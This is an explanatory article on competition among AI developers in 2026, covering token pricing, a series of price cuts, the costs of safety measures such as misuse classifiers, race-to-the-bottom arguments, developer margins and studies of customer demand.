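# Price, release timing and safety spending in competition between AI developers

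## How AI models are sold and what safety work costs

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes software and carries out longer tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the main frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. They compete for customers with one another and with the makers of cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Each developer also pays for work to make its models less likely to cause harm, and how it earns money affects how much of that work it can afford.

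### Ways of selling a model

Business customers commonly buy access to a model through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. They pay by the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI's help pages describe the bill as the sum of charges for input tokens (sent to the model), output tokens (generated by it) and cached input tokens, each at its own rate per million. Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier request, such as a long document or standing instructions. The developer keeps the processed form and charges a fraction of the normal rate for using it again.

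On Anthropic's *Pricing* page, an hour of coding with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, or about 43 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. OpenAI charges half the usual rate for batch jobs, which can wait, and double for fast output, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page. Anthropic has similar terms, and it also sells through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where some customers have negotiated discounts. List prices are therefore only a rough guide to what large customers pay.

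With a subscription, a person or a team pays a flat fee for access up to a usage limit, so the developer bears the risk of heavy use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in its subscription plans for two weeks and then charge for it by usage until the company had enough computing capacity. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* describes an industry-wide shift from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing, which leaves companies with bills they find hard to predict.

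Developers sell some models only to customers they have vetted. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model at the same price but with the safeguards lifted in some areas. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems, could buy it. The programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

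Many users get open-weight models through third parties. Anyone with the hardware can run one, but companies often buy them as a hosted service, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). Several hosts may offer the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models across competing hosts and found that speed, availability, price and answer quality varied for what was nominally the same product. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but their answers were not reliably better. A third-party host sets the price, collects the payment and decides whether to filter traffic for misuse, and the developer has little say in any of this once the weights are public.

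Proprietary and open AI models mostly serve different ends of the market. *State of AI* (2026) found that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, the proprietary models of OpenAI and Anthropic were in the expensive segment, while open models such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen were in the cheap, high-volume one.

### Capability, price and release date

Developers can compete for customers on capability, price and release date. Capability is how well a model does the tasks customers want done. Price includes token prices and subscription fees. Release date matters relative to when a rival offers something comparable. Economists call competition on factors other than price, such as capability and release date, non-price competition.

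A single launch often involves all of these forms of rivalry. In September 2026, Anthropic released an improved Fable 5.1, kept its base price, made cached input cheaper and adjusted the safeguards on the same day. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called this combination a possible new playbook. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic released lower-cost versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). It is therefore hard to tell from a launch alone which form of rivalry drove it, but the distinction still matters because each form puts pressure on different parts of safety spending.

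### Four kinds of safety cost

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff or time that a developer puts into making a model less likely to cause harm.

Fixed costs do not depend on how much customers use the model. They include protecting the model's parameters from theft and alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Staff time is a large part of these costs. In the month before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Moving them meant the company also gave up the work they would otherwise have done.

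Safeguards that run on every query cost more in total as usage grows. The main example is the misuse classifier, a smaller AI system that checks traffic for dangerous requests and blocks the answers. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of serving the model. Its successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A probe that needs very little computation reads the model's internal activations on all traffic, and only the suspicious part, about 5.5 percent in a month-long trial, goes on to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of the new design at about 1 percent. These are the developer's own measurements and cover one type of safeguard, but they show that fixed spending on research can cut a per-query cost by a factor of about twenty in a year without weakening protection.

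Safety work can delay revenue when a developer holds back a model that it could already sell. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026 and said that models of that class would reach all users only once it had strong enough safeguards. Fable 5 followed on June 9. For about two months, the company earned money from only a few dozen organisations when it might have sold to everyone. Computing capacity was also short, so the safeguards may not explain the whole wait.

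Safety measures can make a model less appealing to customers, who dislike refusals and limits. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. When a classifier fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but it happened for most questions about biology and chemistry. Users also complained about a restriction on work to develop frontier models, which Anthropic had not made visible to them. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. These figures don't measure how many sales Anthropic lost because of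 the limits.

Price competition mainly puts pressure on the fixed and per-query costs of safety work. A classifier makes each request more expensive to serve, and if the developer has to match a rival's price cut, it must absorb that expense. Fixed costs come out of the margin, the difference between the price and the cost of serving one more unit, which also has to pay for research and profit. Competition over release dates puts pressure on the time spent on safety work, since a competitor may release first during a month of testing. Competition over capability puts pressure on safety measures that weaken the product. When a request falls back to an older model, the customer gets a weaker product for that request and can compare it with what a rival sells.

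The delays, product restrictions and staffing costs that come with safety work are not fully separate, because pressure to release a model sooner can later lead to more blocked requests or a larger payroll. Anthropic wrote that its priority had been to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It accepted a more restricted product to shorten the delay, and it doubled a team for the same purpose.

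### Computing power as a shared budget

Money is only part of the constraint. Developers run customer services, capability research and safety research on the same chips, and chips in use for one are not available for the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes this as

*i + x + s = 1*

where *i* is the share of computing power that serves customers, *x* the share for capability research and *s* the share for safety research. The baseline scenario sets *x* at 50 percent and *s* at 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers. These are assumptions, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of any company's budget.

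The same model assumes that half of baseline safety progress needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. A developer that raised this share from 5 to 20 percent would then make safety progress only 1.5 times as fast, and it would have to take the extra 15 percentage points from paying customers or from research on its next model. The true returns could be much better or worse than a square root. It is easier to show that computing power is scarce. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans because it lacked capacity. A price cut that attracts a lot of new usage also ties up chips, in addition to any effect on the margin.

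### Why a private firm may spend too little

This matters mainly because developers gain less from safety work than everyone else does, though they do gain something. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the standard view in law and economics that markets reward safe products. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it, and a firm that sells it risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation.

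Regulation can hurt developers. Three days after the Fable 5 launch, the US government learned of a way round the model's safeguards and imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone and lost more than two weeks of sales. Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the episode illustrates the 2019 paper's warning that regulators who cannot measure risk well may be too strict or too lenient.

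Askell and colleagues nonetheless expected these incentives to be weaker for AI than for most products. One reason is externalities, the effects of a decision on people other than the one who makes it. Faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car, but with AI the buyer may hardly be harmed at all. For example, if a court system buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the defendants are the ones harmed. The damage from a very large accident could also exceed what the company or its insurer can pay, and the company does not factor in losses beyond that point. Gan applies the idea of externalities to the speed of development. If a catastrophe would hit every developer, each one that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds.

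Buyers also have trouble judging how safe a model is. Like passengers who cannot inspect aviation software, an AI company's customers cannot easily check its models, because even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. A buyer who cannot tell a safer model from a riskier one has no reason to pay more for it. He et al. needed systematic testing to discover that one hosted deployment of an open-weight model was nearly normal on knowledge questions but badly degraded on multi-step reasoning. Rare failures with grave consequences would be much harder to spot. Developers may misjudge the risk as well, and an overconfident one will spend too little on safety without intending to neglect it.

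The savings from skipping a safety test are immediate, while any resulting harm may come much later. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but this is a poor strategy if the harm is irreversible. Some of the harm may also fall on future generations, who cannot switch to another developer or sue.

### The race to the bottom

A company with no competitors would still have these reasons to spend too little. Competition can add a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers a standard because its rivals do or might, even though all of them would prefer the higher standard if the others kept to it.

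A race to the bottom differs from ordinary cost cutting. When Anthropic replaced an expensive classifier with a cheap one that worked at least as well, it saved money without lowering any standard. A developer that drops a test because it never finds anything is also just cutting costs, whatever its rivals are doing. But a developer is in a race to the bottom if it drops a useful test only because a competitor is about to launch, and would restore the test under a common rule (a limit or duty that binds every developer at once). The phrase can also refer to falling prices, as when Fortune asked of the September 2026 price cuts, "Is it a race to the bottom?"

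Stuart Armstrong and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a race to develop AI could lead developers to cut safety work in response to one another. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied the point to private companies in a 2019 paper. Suppose that several companies are developing a similar system, that coming first is worth more than coming second, and that moving money or staff out of safety would speed up development. If one company cuts its safety work, its expected place improves and the others' get worse, which gives them reason to cut as well. They may end up in about the same order as before, each with a riskier system. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

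The paper contains no data on what companies actually did and is open about how much it assumes. Its argument needs at least a moderate first-mover advantage. The paper acknowledges that this may not exist, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. The paper rejects the idea that companies care only about profit, but assumes it in order to examine a bad case. It also argues that drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the "bottom" to a tolerable level.

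They also did not think that competition inevitably leads companies to underinvest in safety. Companies are more likely to keep up their safety work when they trust one another, when they all gain a lot from restraint and lose a lot without it, and when a firm that cuts back on safety gains little and does little damage to firms that don't. By 2026 Gan could describe competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focus on its size.

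Askell and colleagues' argument is mainly about speed, and they discuss price mainly as a contrast. They described a price war as also a collective action problem, but one with mostly good effects because consumers pay less, and said that prices in such a war often end up close to the cost of producing one more unit. That would leave an AI developer with almost no margin to fund alignment research and security.

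## What AI developers have charged, 2023 to 2026

Token prices have fallen sharply since 2023, though not continuously or for every model. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 in May 2024, and GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. Over that period, OpenAI cut the price of its main model by 96 percent for input and 83 percent for output, while the models became much more capable.

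Chinese developers set even lower prices in May 2024. DeepSeek, a maker of open-weight models, launched V2 at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Within weeks, ByteDance released Doubao at 0.8 yuan for input, Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Since then, DeepSeek's cheapest model has improved a lot but hardly changed in price. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists V4 Flash, from April 2026, at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output.

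Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for its best models until November 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. The 67 percent cut came within two weeks of Google and OpenAI releasing new models, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 pricing cut signals a shift*.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was raising its prices. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and OpenAI doubled both rates with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. The input price of OpenAI's main model had quadrupled since GPT-5. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted that customers would have to pay more, because OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public and new shareholders would want profits. Over the next eight months, both companies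 cut their token prices repeatedly.

### The price cuts of 2026

The table gives standard rates in dollars per million tokens. Most match the developers' own pages, including OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1's cached input come from Woolf.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
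|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Terra (preview) | 2.50 | 15.00 | 0.25 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna (preview) | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
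| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra (cut) | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna (cut) | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (temporary cut) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
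| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

In June, OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts and expected Anthropic to make similar ones, according to *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Businesses had begun to send simple work to cheap models, many of them Chinese. Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. OpenAI thought it was well placed for a price war because it had secured computing power over the previous year for far less than the going rate.

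OpenAI made its first large price cut on July 30, lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model, by 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent. It did not change the price of the flagship, Sol. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the cut came three weeks after the models were introduced, whereas developers often wait months.

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output, compared with $3 and $15 for the previous version, Sonnet 4.6. It made the lower price permanent on August 10. Eleven days later, OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20 percent for input and a third for output, for at least three months.

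On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 cost 20 percent less per token than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as the already discounted GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the developers were in a price war, both releasing cheaper models for businesses to switch to and cutting the prices of their most expensive ones.

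Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 went through more rigorous alignment testing than any of its earlier models, and that outside groups also evaluated it. The company also says it is the first Opus model with cybersecurity and biology safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's. If this account is accurate, Anthropic lowered a price and increased its testing in the same release.

Woolf thought GPT-6 Sol performed poorly. A week later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost the same for input and output and half as much for cached input. Woolf reads the whole sequence as tit for tat between the two companies. The dates fit this, but OpenAI was already planning cuts in June, before most of the moves it was supposedly answering. Both companies also faced competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*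 (2026) described the cheaper American models mainly as an attempt to keep customers from switching to Chinese ones.

### The steady price at the top

None of these cuts lowered the input or output prices of the most capable models. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and Anthropic kept that price from June 9 to November 9. Over the summer, the price of OpenAI's smallest model fell from $1 for input and $6 for output to 10 cents and 50 cents. Output from OpenAI's flagship cost five times as much as output from its smallest model in June, and a hundred times as much by late September.

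The price of the best generally available models had risen before it settled. Anthropic's cost $5 and $25 from November 2025 until Fable 5 appeared as a new, more expensive tier above Opus. OpenAI similarly added Astra above Sol in September. A customer who always bought the best generally available model therefore paid about twice as much per token in September as in May. The fall in OpenAI's middle-tier price also looks smaller over a longer period. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same for output as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and more for input, though it is a far better model.

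A shortage of computing power may explain part of the steady price. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" in which customers wanted more than it could supply. A company in that position gains little by cutting the price of the model that uses the most computing power, since it could not serve all the extra customers. Smaller models use less computing power per token, so the company could more easily meet the extra demand if it cut their prices.

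The price came down once cheaper models were nearly as good. Anthropic said in September that Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work, at 40 percent of its input and output prices. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra in his own use, at a fifth of the price. On November 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates. Neither company has said that its own cheaper model forced the cut, but it must have become harder to charge $50 for output when similar models cost $10 or $20.

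### Why list prices are only a rough guide

Two models with the same headline price can cost very different amounts to use, largely because the price of cached input varies. An agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, rereads the whole conversation at each step, and most of that text comes from the cache. One example is a job that reads 2 million tokens from the cache and 100,000 tokens of new input, and produces 40,000 tokens of output. Excluding the fee for writing to the cache, this job cost $5 with Fable 5, made up of $2 for cached input, $1 for new input and $2 for output. With Fable 5.1 it cost $3.50 at the same headline price. With GPT-6 Astra, which also charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it still cost $5. With Fable 5.2 the job costs $2.80, which is 44 percent less than in June, although the headline price was cut by only 20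 percent.

A typical customer's saving is less certain. Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of spending on coding agents, so Fable 5.1's 75 percent cut to the cached price would lower the bill by 70 to 75 percent. Anthropic estimates a saving of about 25 percent for typical workloads, including gains in efficiency. If Anthropic's figure is right, cache reads make up no more than about a third of a typical bill. Woolf's estimate could hold only for very long agent sessions.

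Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical rates, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task, although the two models have the same input and output prices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* points out that the comparison was somewhat uneven, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. Even so, a seller's choice of setting can easily affect the bill more than a 20 percent price cut.

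On July 30, OpenAI kept its subscription prices the same but made Terra and Luna count for less against each plan's allowance, so subscribers could use them more for the same fee. Anthropic raised its rate limits when it launched Opus 5.5. Heavy users can pay far less through a subscription than at list price. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of Fable 5 tokens in one day on a $100-a-month plan.

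Discounts and surcharges complicate comparisons over time. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Sol as half the price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but based this on a temporary discount. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output at launch, and GPT-6 Sol's prices were 60 percent and 67 percent lower than those. OpenAI first promised the temporary rate until at least November 21 and later extended it to November 30. Sonnet 5's temporary price became its normal one. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, requests to that model with more than 272,000 input tokens cost twice the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output.

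Actual spending per token avoids some of these problems. In data that Woolf reproduces, the average cost of a token on Vercel, a platform that passes requests to many developers' models, fell to 43 percent of its April level by October. Part of that fall would come from customers switching to cheaper models, so the figure does not measure the price of any one model.

### Three causes of a price cut

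A developer can lower its price because serving the model has become cheaper, because it accepts a thinner margin, or because it is willing to sell below cost. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $8 per million tokens. If better software has also reduced the cost of serving them from $4 to $2, the margin stays at $6. If the cost is still $4, the margin falls from $6 to $4. If the cost was $9 and hasn't changed, a $1 profit becomes a $1 loss. Customers see the same price cut in each case, but the developer has very different amounts left for research, safety work and profit.

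OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their price cuts to lower serving costs. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs on OpenAI's chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Gains of that size could pay for the 20 percent cut to Terra's price, but they fall well short of the 80 percent cut to Luna's. Even if both gains applied in full to Luna, they would lower its serving cost by only about 30 percent.

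OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, so it may have had savings that it had not yet passed on. In that case, Luna's launch price included a large margin, and OpenAI gave up much of it. The other possibility is that OpenAI now sells Luna at or below cost. Woolf points to an OpenAI chart in which Luna, at its old price, would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That gives OpenAI a reason to cut the price by as much as it did, whether or not Luna had become cheaper to serve.

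Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1, which could mean that each token takes less chip time. In its share prospectus, Anthropic says it made the September price reductions "while preserving our margins". If it means percentage margins, it still earns less on each token. A 60 percent margin is $6 on a price of $10 but only $4.80 on a price of $8, so the developer has to sell 25 percent more tokens to earn the same amount.

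Selling below cost can make sense for a company that hopes to win customers and raise prices later. In March, Axios wrote that AI companies effectively lost money on every complex query, and compared them to Uber and Amazon. The article also cited PitchBook, a financial data company, which estimated Anthropic's margin at minus 94 percent in 2024 and about plus 40 percent in 2025. A company with a 40 percent margin may lose money on some users, but not on most of its sales.

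### What the developers earn

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives the best evidence on margins so far. In the first half of the year, the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers. That left about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After partner fees and marketing, 66 cents remained.

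These figures show that Anthropic was not selling at a loss overall. If Willison's tokens cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of list price, his $110 day cost the company about $17, and six such days would use up the monthly subscription fee. Anthropic would lose money on a subscriber who used that much every day, but most subscribers presumably use much less.

The margin also looks high partly because Anthropic counts training new models as research and development rather than as a cost of sales. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter, so it has to keep paying for new ones to maintain its sales. Counting half of research and development, an arbitrary share, as a cost of sales would lower the margin to about 55.5 percent. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year,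 although it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the April to June quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

The half-year ended on June 30, before most of the price cuts in the table. For the period after that, Anthropic says it preserved its margins, while Kharazian thinks the price war is reducing what both companies can earn. Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because the company could face legal action if a claim in its prospectus turned out to be misleading, but it made the statement before the November cut.

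Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts for computing power will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for that capacity even if sales slow down, while its customers are free to leave. Idle chips would also give Anthropic a new reason to cut prices, because it would be better off selling their capacity at almost any price above the cost of running them, even one too low to cover the contracts.

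Much less is known about OpenAI, which has filed confidentially for a share sale but put off the listing until 2027, so it has not had to publish comparable accounts. In March, Axios reported a projection that the company would use up $14 billion in cash in 2026, after $8 to $9 billion in 2025. That total includes the cost of training new models, so a company could use up as much cash and still earn a good margin on every token. Google and Meta sell AI as part of much larger businesses and do not report what they earn on tokens. For every frontier developer except Anthropic, outsiders can see how far prices have fallen but not how much of the fall came from lower margins.

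## Whether customers choose by capability, price or release date

A price cut or an early release puts pressure on rivals only if customers respond. Most of the evidence on this comes from services that pass requests to many developers' models and from records of company payments. It suggests that customers pay high prices for models they trust with difficult work, and choose mainly by price for simple work in bulk. A newly launched model can gain a lot of usage within days, but the leading model rarely keeps its lead for more than a few months.

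### What happens when a new model appears

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked the daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025, for a total of 16,584 observations, each of one model on one day. Fradkin compared usage before and after the launches of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gained users quickly, and the initial jump levelled off within a few weeks.

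Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not visibly from OpenAI, DeepSeek or Meta. When the Gemini models came out, usage of competing models did not clearly fall either. Fradkin concludes that some launches expand the market and that customers do not see models as interchangeable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though its input price was more than twice as high and it scored lower on a coding benchmark (60 percent without extended reasoning, against 73 percent). The benchmark may not have measured something programmers valued, or Claude may have had a stronger brand or worked better with their tools.

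However, a rival can lose market share even if its usage does not fall. Total usage on OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day in those three months, so a model whose usage stayed flat lost about four-fifths of its share. Fradkin's graphs are good evidence that existing customers did not rush to leave, but they do not show who would have won the new business if Google had launched later.

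*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the OpenRouter analysis to December 2025 and added records of companies' purchases through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. The usage Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost exactly matched the usage Claude 3.7 gained, and Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced much of Claude 3.7's usage. On Azure, the share of customers using the two most popular models fell steeply after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Those two models were probably OpenAI's own, because Azure sold few other widely used models at the time.

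xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 made the fastest gain in the study, winning a very large share of OpenRouter usage within a week of its launch in August 2025. Usage of the other leading models stayed on its earlier trend. Capability alone can't explain the jump, because xAI had made deals with coding tools, and one of them, Roo Code, offered the model for free.

The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and none had existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a market leader early in the year, was almost unused by December. Developers' positions were somewhat more stable than those of individual models, since a company can replace its own model and keep the customer, as Anthropic did. Even so, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the platform at some point that year.

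### How strongly customers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If it is −1, a small price cut leaves revenue unchanged. Elasticity is hard to measure for AI models because better models tend to have both higher prices and more customers, so high prices can seem to reduce sales only a little.

Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model on the same day. They estimated

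*log Q = β log P + controls*

where *Q* is the number of tokens a host served in a day, *P* is its price per input token and *β* is the elasticity. The controls include the host's speed, the delay before an answer starts and the longest text it accepts. In the preferred version, they also remove anything that affects all hosts of a model on a given day and any lasting difference between hosts.

The estimated price elasticity of demand is −1.11, based on 32,539 observations. At that elasticity, a host that cut its price by 20 percent would sell about 28 percent more tokens and earn about 2.5 percent more revenue. The standard error is 0.22, so the true elasticity could plausibly lie between about −0.7 and −1.5, and the price cut could instead reduce revenue. Without controls for the model, the estimate is only −0.55, which shows how much differences in quality can distort the result.

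This elasticity measures how customers move between hosts of one model, and is weak evidence of how they would move between OpenAI and Anthropic. Prices of closed models varied too little for the same method to work. OpenRouter's software also picks hosts partly by price unless the customer chooses one, so some of the measured response is automatic. If every host cut its price at once, none would win customers from the others, and the response would be smaller, so Demirer and colleagues expect lower prices to reduce total spending in the short run. Over several years, firms may find new uses for cheap tokens, and demand could respond much more.

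Customers do not choose models on price alone. At the same score on an index of eight benchmarks, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. Yet their share of OpenRouter tokens rose only from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 percent of tokens on average, although they cost six times as much as open ones.

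Most customers do not buy the best model available. In December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower on the index, while the best scored over 0.7. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, and translation customers used models with an average score of 0.32. Over the year, the median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 while the average input price paid stayed close to $1 per million tokens. As prices fell, customers seem to have mostly bought better models rather than reduced their bills.

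OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, according to Nagle and Yue, and almost half of its recent traffic is programming. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes its typical customer as a developer who wants the cheapest useful model from a very large selection. These customers probably care more about price than most, which makes the popularity of expensive closed models there more striking.

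### Usage and spending in 2026

DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's model gateway rose from under 1 percent in April 2026 to 17 percent in May, but its share of spending stayed near 1 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Almost all of the new usage went to the V4 models, which Korman (2026) announced in *Deepseek V4 on AI Gateway* on April 23, so May was their first full month.

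Vercel argues that price alone can't explain DeepSeek's growth, because earlier cheap models hadn't grown like this. In its view, V4 was the first model at such a low price that was good enough for finished products. This is plausible, and it suggests that customers chose V4 for its capability as well as its price.

The table combines these figures with Vercel's figures for April (*AI Gateway production index*), June (*Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026) and July (*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). Vercel values all usage at list prices, so the spending shares don't reflect discounts.

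| Month in 2026 | Anthropic, share of tokens | Anthropic, share of spending | DeepSeek, share of tokens | Open-weight developers, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 26% | 61% | under 1% | under 4% |
| May | 32% | 65% | 17% | under 4% |
| June | 32% | 61% | 23% | under 4% |
| July | 30% | 65% | about 25% | 8.6% |

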